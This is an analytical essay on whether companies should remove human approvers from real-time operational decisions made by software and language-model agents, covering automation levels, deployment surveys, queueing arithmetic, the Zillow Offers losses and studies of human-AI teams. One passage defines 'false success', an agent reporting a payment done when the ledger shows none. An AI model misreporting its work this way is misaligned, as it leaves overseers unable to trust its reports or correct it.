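# Self-verifying autonomous decision systems in enterprises: the case for and against removing people from real-time operational decisions

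## Operational decisions and the place of people in them

Companies make many small, repeated decisions, such as whether to reorder a part, release a payment or move work from one server to another. For decades, software has made some of these decisions and prepared many others for a person to approve. Companies now also give them to systems built on language models, and some executives and vendors argue that the human approver should be removed. They say that events move too fast for human approval and that the software can check its own work. In this debate, an autonomous decision system is one that makes a decision and carries it out without anyone's approval, and a self-verifying system also checks its own work.

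A clerk, a fixed rule or a language-model system can handle a supplier invoice that does not match its order. For example, a manufacturer orders 500 valves at €40 each, or €20,000 in all. The warehouse receives only 480, but the supplier bills for 500 at €41, or €20,500. A clerk in accounts payable can phone the buyer, who remembers accepting the new price, learn that the missing 20 valves are on a lorry, and pay €19,680 for the 480 that arrived. If the company instead has a rule to hold every invoice that exceeds its order by more than 2%, it holds this one, which is 2.5% over. A language-model system can search the correspondence, find the buyer's email about the price, ask the supplier for a corrected invoice and pay €19,680 within the hour. If that email was about a different valve, the system has overpaid by €480 without anyone at the company knowing.

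The decision about the invoice is operational, meaning that it is made often and within a policy someone has already set. Choosing the 2% tolerance is a tactical decision, because it changes how the process treats every later invoice. Whether to make pumps at all is a strategic decision. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes tactical from operational decisions partly by time. A manager's decision to change a process takes a few weeks to a few months to take effect, whereas operational techniques act on cases already running. A badly chosen tolerance does damage across thousands of invoices, and someone who looks at them one at a time may never notice.

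Decision latency is the time from an event to the action taken on it. A real-time decision is one that loses most of its value, or causes harm, if it comes after a deadline set by events, such as pressure rising in a boiler. Frequent decisions are not always urgent. A company that receives a million invoices a year, each due in thirty days, has a large workload but no such deadline. It can hire more clerks to handle the invoices, but hiring would not help it meet a deadline of ten milliseconds, because people cannot react that fast.

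### Four kinds of deciding software

People on both sides of the debate say "AI" or "automation" for at least four different things, which fail in different ways.

A fixed rule, like the 2% tolerance, maps conditions to actions that someone wrote down beforehand. An auditor can read the rule and know what it will do with any invoice. Fixed rules are weak in cases nobody foresaw, where, as Dumas and colleagues note, an automated system of this kind may have to halt or wait for a person.

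An optimiser searches for the best action under a stated objective and stated constraints. It might pick payment dates for a thousand invoices to collect the most early-payment discounts while keeping the cash balance above a floor. It is easy to check that a proposed schedule keeps the balance above the floor, but much harder to check that the cash forecast behind it was right.

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts something to reduce the difference. Engineers can often analyse in advance whether the loop will settle or oscillate, provided that the sensor reads correctly and the controlled system behaves like their model of it.

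The newest kind is the agent, software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a purchasing or payment system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. Because the agent in the invoice example chose its own steps, it could search old emails without a written rule for doing so. For the same reason, nobody can list beforehand everything it might do.

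Real systems mix these kinds. An agent may call an optimiser, and a fixed rule may cap what the agent can spend. Even so, evidence about one kind does not apply to another. Controllers have adjusted industrial valves for generations without a person approving each movement, but we can infer very little from this about whether an agent should make purchases without approval.

### Where a person can stand

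A person can have one of three roles in such a system. An approver must say yes before a particular decision takes effect ("human in the loop"). A supervisor watches the running system and can stop it but does not approve each decision ("human on the loop"). A policy author sets the rules and limits in advance and reviews the results afterwards, perhaps in a monthly sample. Companies use these phrases loosely. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, uses "in the loop" for people and AI passing work back and forth, which does not necessarily give the people a right to refuse anything.

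Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers finer gradations. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A company can automate each to a different degree. For example, software may read an invoice and compare it with the order while a clerk still decides what to pay. For choosing an action, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. The last column below matches this scale to the three places for convenience; the match is not part of the original.

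| Level | What the software does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Decides |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | Approver |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a set time | Supervisor |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Supervisor or later reviewer |
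| 8 | Acts, and reports if a person asks | Policy author and reviewer |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | Policy author, with a partial view |
| 10 | Acts with no report and no room for intervention | None |

Levels 5 and 6 look similar, but they differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the clerk is on holiday, the supplier waits for its money at level 5 but gets paid at level 6. This difference matters as much as who has the right to respond.

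Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question how well levels-of-automation models predict human performance in complex workplaces and whether they are useful to designers of highly automated systems. So the levels are best treated as terms for describing a system. If a payment system runs at level 6, we know what the clerk may do but not whether the clerk will catch a wrong price.

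### The argument for removing the approver

*The shift from workflow automation to autonomous enterprises* is a representative example of the advocates' case. It is an opinion piece by Gorpynich, a company co-founder and chief technology officer. He argues that companies have put agents on top of workflows "designed for a slower, more predictable business environment", and should instead ask which decisions can safely move closer to execution. He proposes five levels of autonomy. At the second, software makes bounded decisions in a clearly scoped domain and people handle the exceptions. At the third, agents coordinate across departments. At the fourth, they plan, execute, monitor and correct their own work within policies that people set. He envisions "self-correcting" systems that measure their actions against outcomes and adjust. He is cautious about timing, and thinks moving from the second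 level to the third is a realistic goal for the next two to five years in high-volume areas with good data and controls.

Set out as premises, the case for removing the approver runs like this:

1. Some operational decisions must come faster than people can make them.
2. For those decisions, approval by a person adds little protection.
3. The system can check its own decisions well enough.
4. The errors that remain stay within known bounds, and someone answers for them.

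Therefore the approver should go.

The argument depends on all four. Speed alone is not enough, because a company that cannot decide in time can fall back on a safe default, the action that follows automatically when no person or system has made or checked a decision before the deadline. For the invoice, the safe default is to hold the payment. Some processes have no safe default (a power grid cannot pause while someone thinks), and the pressure to let software decide is much greater there.

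Self-verification is a check of a decision by the system that made it, or by a copy relying on the same information. The agent does this when it rereads the buyer's email and again concludes that the price is €41. Independent verification uses a method and information that do not depend on the deciding system, as when the payment software fetches the agreed price from a signed contract that the agent cannot edit. The difference matters because a decider and its checker tend to make errors on the same cases, which are called correlated errors. A second copy of the agent may well misread the email just as the first did. False success occurs when a system reports a task as done although the records it was meant to change show otherwise, for example when the agent reports that it has paid the supplier but the ledger contains no payment.

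Even a perfect check of this sort verifies only that a decision meets a rule or goal. Establishing that the rule or goal is the right one is a separate task, called validation. For example, the agent can prove that every payment fell within the 2% tolerance while a supplier who has noticed the tolerance pads each bill by 1.9%.

Companies usually bound errors with a hard limit, a restriction that is enforced by the system carrying out the action and that the deciding software cannot override. For example, a bank might reject any payment above €25,000 from the agent's account. Instructing the agent never to pay more than €25,000 is not a hard limit, because it works only if the agent follows it. A limit on individual payments caps each loss, but capping the losses in a day also requires a limit on the daily total. Hard limits also do not determine who is responsible for a loss, which is partly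 a legal question.

A simpler version of the argument does not depend on a deadline. It holds that human approval is expensive, so a company should stop paying for it wherever the software does well enough. Only this version applies to the invoice. It is harder to defend than the argument from speed, because the clerk has time to check the invoice and the advocate must show that the check is worth less than it costs.

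### How much companies delegate

The more detailed evidence on practice comes from the people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and collected 306 responses to a 47-question online survey. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents prepare requests for insurance approval, assist sales staff and triage software incidents, among other tasks.

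The survey found that 68% of the systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams run their agents inside a workflow that the team laid out beforehand. The insurance agent always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the sequence. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Others gave their agents read-only access or applied rule-based checks before any change reached the live system.

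The study's best-known figure is that 74% rely on human evaluation. Thirty-one respondents answered that question, so 74% is about 23 systems. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% selected a language model acting as judge, while 42% selected rules. Their answers therefore don't establish the abstract's claim that these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The 74% is also not the share of systems with a human approver, because "human evaluation" includes experts who test an agent during development as well as staff who check its output in live use. The interviews are better evidence of whether people approve a system's output. At one company, engineers carry out what an operations agent recommends. Every interviewed team that uses a model as judge pairs it with human review. At two of them, the judge's confidence score determines which cases go to experts, who also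 see a random sample of the rest.

These builders mostly wanted to save labour. Among respondents, 80% named higher productivity as a reason for building the agent, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named reducing risk. Two thirds said that a response time of minutes or longer was acceptable, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed cases needed real-time answers, some of them voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation. So the argument from speed applies to a minority of the agents in the study. But this is weaker evidence against that argument than it looks, because language-model agents in 2025 were slow, and a company that needed decisions within milliseconds would have used a rule or a controller, which the study did not cover.

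Pan and colleagues recruited participants through a summit, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published a year later, supports the same conclusion. It reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to which 196 financial firms responded. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), about 80% had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions on which people then decide, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*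 (2026), the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector; 2% of 105 is about two firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had also reported 2% for fully autonomous decision-making, but as a share of AI use cases, not of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

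Commercial surveys are much less consistent. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a consultancy's press release on a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm surveyed, and 90% of the retailers, restrict agents to looking things up. Roy's *Not quite automatic* (2026) reports that 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions from end to end, with little or no routine human involvement. These findings conflict partly because they cover different kinds of software. Roy's covers decision optimisation with AI, which includes optimisers and predictive models, while the other two surveys asked about agents.

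Survey figures also depend partly on how the questions are worded. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of companies with autonomous agents let some changes to live software go through on automated checks alone, or are preparing to within a year. This figure combines current practice with plans. The same survey put it at 75% a month earlier. Companies rarely rebuild their controls in a month, so the drop seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered.

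Respondents may also not know the answer. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A manager who cannot audit the actions can only guess how many went through without approval. All these percentages also count companies or respondents, not decisions. A firm whose agent reorders printer paper and a firm whose agent pays every supplier both answer yes, and the percentages don't measure how often either agent was wrong.

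Logs avoid some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 individual actions that agents built on the company's models took through software tools. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The paper also followed users of Anthropic's own programming tool over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. In the terms used here, users moved from approver to supervisor even though no deadline forced them to.

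Nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where a test can expose a mistake within minutes and engineers can usually undo it, so the pattern may not hold for purchasing or payments. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, without people inspecting the underlying data. The logs also don't show what happens inside the customer's systems, so a payment that looks automatic in the logs may still be waiting for a clerk's signature.

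## When events move faster than people can decide

The case for removing human approvers starts from the premise that some operational decisions are needed sooner than people can make them. People can be too slow in two ways. In a latency problem, a single decision is due before even an idle person could respond. In a throughput problem, any one decision could wait for a reviewer, but decisions arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them.

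Advocates tend to conflate decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them with decisions that wait because reviewers are busy. UnifyApps' *Five decisions you can’t scale with humans in the loop* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, lists support triage, approvals, prioritisation, routing and exception handling. Its complaint about approvals, which include expense reports, access requests and contract changes, is that they pile up. A reviewer with no backlog could handle any of these in time. Agarwal, an executive at the IT-services company The Judge Group, discusses handing over supplier selection, budget reallocation and workforce scheduling. He counts speed among the core arguments, but part of the delay he describes is "calendar friction", the wait until the right person is free.

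### How a queue makes a quick decision slow

Suppose one reviewer handles 20 cases an hour on average, or three minutes each, and 18 cases arrive each hour. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours:

average time = 1 / (cases handled per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With 18 arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(20 − 18), or half an hour. The reviewer spends three minutes on the case, and it waits for the other 27. With 19.5 arrivals, the average is 1/(20 − 19.5), or two hours, so an 8% increase in workload quadruples the delay. At 20 arrivals or more, the backlog grows without limit.

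The formula assumes a single reviewer, cases that arrive at random at a steady average rate, and handling times that vary at random, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The two-hour delay would fall to about one hour if every case took exactly three minutes, and it gets longer if invoices bunch at the end of the month. Two hours is also a long-run average. A queue this close to capacity takes many days to build up, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty tray will see shorter delays.

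When 19.5 cases arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time to a decision from two hours to about four minutes. Sending the first reviewer only a random half of the cases cuts it to about six minutes, but the other half then goes through with no approver, which is part of what the advocates want. Adding reviewers cannot bring the average below the three minutes it takes to read a case, so it cannot meet a ten-second deadline.

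Overload can be mistaken for slow decision-making. If the reviewer takes cases in order, the share that takes longer than *t* hours, including the wait, is e^(−(20 − arrivals per hour) × *t*). With a one-hour deadline, the reviewer misses about 14% of cases at 18 arrivals an hour and about 61% at 19.5. A manager who sees most deadlines missed may conclude that people are too slow for the work, even though two reviewers would meet nearly all of them.

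Volume alone can still make review impractical. Reviewing a million invoices a year at three minutes each takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time clerks, which a large company might well pay for. At that rate, a billion card payments a year would take about 30,000 clerks, more than any bank would hire for the job. This is an argument about cost, though, and people could still review the large or unusual cases.

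### Which decisions need machine speed

The times below are orders of magnitude and vary between companies.

| Decision | Time available | What sets the deadline | Can a person approve each one in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for advertising space on a web page that is loading | About a tenth of a second | Rules of the auction | No |
| Accept or refuse a card payment | A second or two | A customer waiting to pay | No |
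| Make up for a large power station that fails | Seconds for the first response, minutes for the rest | Physics of the grid | Not the first response |
| Protect a computer system against a newly published flaw | Hours to days | Attackers | Usually, with someone on duty |
| Reorder a stocked part | Days | Remaining stock and delivery time | Yes |
| Choose a supplier | Weeks | Contract dates | Yes |

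A warehouse that has 600 valves and uses 40 a day will run out in 15 days. If the supplier takes 10 days to deliver, someone has 5 days to place the order. A warehouse with 20,000 different parts has 20,000 such deadlines. It may well want software to place the orders, but only because there are so many orders to place.

So events move faster than people can decide in the first two rows and in the first seconds of the third. Those cases mostly suit fixed rules, statistical scores and feedback controllers. An agent that consults a language model several times before acting usually needs seconds or minutes, which is too long for an advertising auction. The argument from latency is therefore weakest for such agents, which are the subject of most of the current debate. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that most builders of agents could accept slow responses.

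An agent's speed is an advantage when there is too little time for a person to decide but enough for a language model. Defence against cyberattacks is the best candidate. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach an hour before the end of 2026 and a minute in 2028. An engineer on duty can approve an urgent repair within a day, but a committee that meets weekly can't. An hour would put even the engineer under pressure, and a minute would be too short for anyone to approve a repair. The mean excludes flaws that are never attacked, so it overstates the urgency of a typical repair. The opinion piece also limits its argument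 to "a specific class of decisions" and says people should keep deciding in planning, logistics and personnel.

### Speed that automation creates

Attackers are fast because they have automated, and defenders have to automate in response. This suggests an objection to the premise that events move too fast for people to decide. Some deadlines exist only because other people's software is fast, so we should not treat them as inevitable.

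This happens on financial exchanges. Suppose a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York follow the same share index. When the futures price jumps, the fund is briefly on sale at its old price, and whoever gets an order to New York first can buy it for less than it is now worth. An exchange that processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival, gives the whole profit to a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead. The dealers who posted the old price race to withdraw it, but they often lose, and they make up for their losses by quoting worse prices to everyone. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) illustrates the spending on this race with a privately built $300 million project from 2010.

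Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), call the race for speed a symptom of flawed market design. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second and executes them together at one price. A trader who receives news a thousandth of a second before another then benefits only if the news breaks in the last thousandth of a second before the orders close, or about 1% of the time. Otherwise both traders reach the same auction and compete on price. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argue that continuous markets rest on an implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast, and that batching would make the market less prone to small flash crashes. Batching would remove most of the reward for extra speed, but a tenth of a second is still far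 too short for a person to approve each trade.

Pricing software can create urgency in the same way. For example, two online shops might sell the same book. One shop's rule sets its price 1% below its rival's. The other shop has no copy in stock and would have to buy one to fill an order, so its rule sets its price 25% above its rival's. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds the book costs more than eight times as much as it did at the start. If the shops reprice daily, someone has more than a week to notice. If they reprice every minute, a pace no customer asked for, the same increase takes ten minutes.

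A trading firm can answer that it did not design the exchange. If it waits for a person and its rivals don't, it loses the trade and the market is as fast as before. This is right for a single firm, which is why Cramton and colleagues address their proposal to exchanges. The argument is much less convincing for the bookshops. A shop that reprices once a day may lose some sales to quicker rivals, but it can stay in business, and it can cap its prices whatever its rivals do. The argument is even less convincing for deadlines that a company sets itself, such as a promise to settle refund claims within a minute, because managers who cite that promise as proof that people are too slow could also change it.

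### Buying time with a hold

A system can often take a safe default action, such as holding a payment, until a person is free to decide. But holds cost money, and most of the cost comes from false alarms.

Suppose a bank's software flags suspicious card payments averaging €100, and one flagged payment in ten is fraudulent. Refusing ten of them prevents one fraud, which saves €100, but turns away nine honest customers. If each of those nine refusals costs the bank €5 in fees and goodwill, the bank loses €45 and refusing is worthwhile. If each costs €15, it loses €135 and would do better to let all ten payments through. A better detector could change the answer, and so could a cheaper check, such as a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment.

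UnifyApps recognises the trade-off in its test for removing the person, which has three conditions: the decision comes up more often than people can thoughtfully review, the downside of delay exceeds the downside of error, and the company can make the rules and context explicit. To apply the second condition, a company needs to know how likely errors are. Sending €20,000 to a fraudster is far worse than paying a supplier a day late, but if it happens once in a million payments, the expected loss is two cents a payment, and delaying every payment to prevent it would be absurd. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is €200 a payment, which is worth a day's delay for nearly any supplier. UnifyApps gives no error rates, so a company cannot tell from the post which of its own approvals pass the test.

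As a middle course, the software can take a limited step at once and leave the rest to a person. It can block a card for ten minutes, disconnect one laptop from the network, or pay the undisputed part of an invoice. This works when the step is easy to undo and its effects stay contained. The Cipher Brief also recommends that companies and armed forces distinguish actions on these two grounds. On a power grid, the closest equivalent is to cut off some customers automatically, which is expensive and unpleasant.

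### Fast events and changed conditions

Quick decisions don't help when conditions have changed since the software was trained, and they can make things worse, because a fast system makes many decisions before anyone sees how the first ones turned out. Zillow Offers, the house-buying business of the US property website Zillow, is a well-documented example.

Zillow launched its home-buying business in April 2018. It made cash offers to owners, renovated the houses it bought and resold them for a small margin. On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said the plan depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead, and that it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. None of this required machine speed, because a homeowner can wait a day for an offer.

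Two points is a narrow band for something as hard to value as a house. Zillow's 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*) puts its valuation model's median error at 7.26% for homes that are not on the market, and estimating a present value is easier than forecasting a future one. The plan could still work if the errors cancelled out. If a thousand offers each miss by about 7%, independently and in both directions, the errors average out to less than half of 1%. But if the market turns and every forecast is 5% too high, the average error is 5%, however many houses the company buys.

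The market turned in the summer of 2021. According to Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in a related lawsuit, the company had adjusted its pricing during the boom to avoid offering sellers too little. When price growth slowed, those adjustments began to make its offers too high. Fortune (2022) traced one house outside Cincinnati that Zillow bought for $350,000, though the owners had listed it at $338,500. Zillow asked $366,000 and sold it after three months for $329,000, a loss of 6% before costs.

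Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). At that rate, with three to six months between purchase and resale, the company would buy roughly 10,000 to 19,000 houses before learning what the first one resold for. Unsold listings and falling asking prices give earlier hints, but only if someone is looking for them.

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, cut about a quarter of its staff and write down its stock of houses by about $304 million. Write-downs for the year came to $407.9 million, and the division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax. On the earnings call, Zillow said that, on average, it had gained 5.76% on each house in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

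People as well as software set Zillow's offers, according to investors who are suing the company. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) sets out their allegation that Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and the views of pricing analysts. They allege that it then had purchasing managers raise the algorithm's prices by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in a quarter. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates, so that renovations fell behind and it had to hold houses for longer. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true, and Zillow denies fraud. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that the company lost its last attempt to stop the class action in October 2026. A judge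 has set the trial for September 2027, according to Beck (2026), in *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*.

A defender of automation can fairly reply that Zillow had people in the process and they did no better than the model, or did worse if the investors are right. An approver who looked at the Cincinnati house in the summer of 2021 would have seen a slightly generous offer in a rising market and would probably have approved it. Only someone who compared forecasts with resale prices across thousands of houses could have seen the error, and that person would also have needed the authority to stop buying. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, told investors that the company could have adjusted its models and continued, but that it would be naive to expect no more shocks of this kind. A limit on the number of unsold houses would have capped the loss even if nobody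 had predicted the market's turn.

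## What a human approver adds

The second premise in the case for removing approvers is that their approval adds little protection. How much protection is enough to justify a review depends on the time and money the review takes.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a company's software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and each error costs the company *L*. A review costs *k*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors in time to prevent the loss. Without review, the company loses *pL* per decision on average. The reviewer saves *c* times that amount, so a review pays if

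c > k / (pL)

If a review costs $2, 2% of decisions are wrong and each error costs $500, the company loses an average of $10 per decision without review. Review saves more than it costs if the reviewer catches more than 20% of the errors. Even a reviewer who misses three in four saves an average of $2.50 per $2 review. Evidence that people miss most errors is therefore not enough to show that review costs more than it saves.

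As the software improves, a reviewer must catch a larger share of its errors to be worth the cost. At an error rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is $2.50 per decision and the reviewer must catch 80% of the errors to break even. Below 0.4%, even a reviewer who catches every error costs more than the errors do, so a company can be right to remove an excellent reviewer.

Reviewers also reject decisions that were correct. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct decisions, at a cost of *R* each time, the condition becomes

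c > (k + (1 − p) × f × R) / (pL)

Suppose that rejecting a sound order costs $100 in delay and rework. To break even, a reviewer who rejects 1% of sound orders must catch about 30% of errors instead of 20%, and one who rejects 5% must catch 69%. At 10%, the reviews and wrong rejections together cost $11.80 per decision, more than the $10 at stake, so even catching every error would not cover the cost.

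Both formulas use the software's error rate, which a company doesn't know if it never checks the software's decisions. Reviewing a few hundred decisions chosen at random may be worthwhile even where reviewing all of them isn't.

### Why approvers miss errors

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks that people who have to approve an agent's actions again and again soon get worse at catching mistakes. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him telling The Register that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice. A Citigroup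 trader dismissed a string of warnings before a mistaken order went out in 2022. Brandwine's account is plausible, but The Next Web reports no measurements of how much or how fast approvers get worse.

According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted software changes after incidents in which it lost orders and revenue. Internal documents linked a trend of incidents to such changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, a person already stood between the AI and the live system in that incident, and the new reviews add a more senior one.

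The engineer's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on this and on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A clerk who sees the message "Price of €41 confirmed by email. Approve?" has an answer before looking at the invoice. If the clerk saw only the order, the delivery note and the invoice, they would have to work out what the company owes. Shorter shifts won't eliminate automation bias, because it can affect the first review of the morning as well as the four-hundredth.

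Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower decline in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and so is least ready to step in when it matters most. The problem is most serious for a supervisor who must suddenly take over a failing system, but it also affects approvers. A clerk who has not negotiated with a supplier for two years may no longer know that €41 is a strange price for a valve.

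### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what an approver does. The paper reports each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

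People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). For a company considering removing its approver, the relevant comparison is between the system alone and the system with a person. Adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Where the person was better alone, the combination beat the person (*g* = 0.46) and therefore beat the AI by even more.

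Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that produced both results with the same set-up. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding people raised the errors per hundred cases from 27 to 31 for the hotel reviews and cut them from 27 to 10 for the birds. With the hotel reviews, people may have corrected some of the AI's errors, but they more often overruled it when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also bad at judging when to trust it.

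Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 420 papers on generative AI, including language models. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call that comparison exploratory. An approver, however, usually judges the same question the software has just answered. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

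Both analyses mix very different tasks, and many of the experiments measure performance by accuracy, which counts every error equally. As Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024, a person who prevents a few very costly errors may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Nineteen of the errors cost $50 each and one costs $10,000. A reviewer catches only the $10,000 error and wrongly rejects 30 sound decisions at $20 each. Accuracy falls from 98% to about 95%, which would count as a failure in an experiment that measured accuracy, but the reviewer has saved $10,000 at a cost of $600 in wrong rejections and $2,000 in reviews.

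### Managers who overrule the software

Experienced employees may know things about a business that volunteers in an experiment don't. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether this knowledge helps at a car-parts retailer. The company's software flagged underperforming parts for removal from stores, and its buyers vetoed more than half of the suggestions. For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the vetoes in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the rest (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). Following the vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77%.

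For parts new to the market, however, the vetoes raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these parts, but the buyers could ask suppliers, who see early demand because they also sell parts to car dealers for warranty repairs. The vetoes lost money overall because the vast majority of parts were not new.

People may do better if they contribute what they know before the software decides. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a field experiment at a spare-parts chain in which merchants could change the demand forecast fed into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. This experiment and the one that found a 5.77% loss covered different decisions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the benefit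 of intervening earlier.

Most of that gain came from a small part of the range. The *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* divides 17,476 products into ten groups by each product's gross margin in the previous year. The top two groups produced about 97% of the net gain. In three of the lower groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether margins were high or low. The company could have used the previous year's margins to choose which forecasts to adjust, leaving most of the range alone and keeping nearly all the gain.

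The appendix also explains how people with useful knowledge can still make a forecast worse. Let *e* be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let *a* be the amount the merchant adds. The variance of the error after the change is

var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a)

The merchant's inconsistency increases the second term. The third term, which depends on how *e* and *a* vary together, is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if the third term is negative enough to outweigh the second. In the experiment, var(a) was about 2,361 and cov(e, a) about −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance by roughly 1,770. If the covariance had been half as large, the changes would have increased the variance by about 300, even though merchants would still have been adjusting forecasts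 in the right direction on average.

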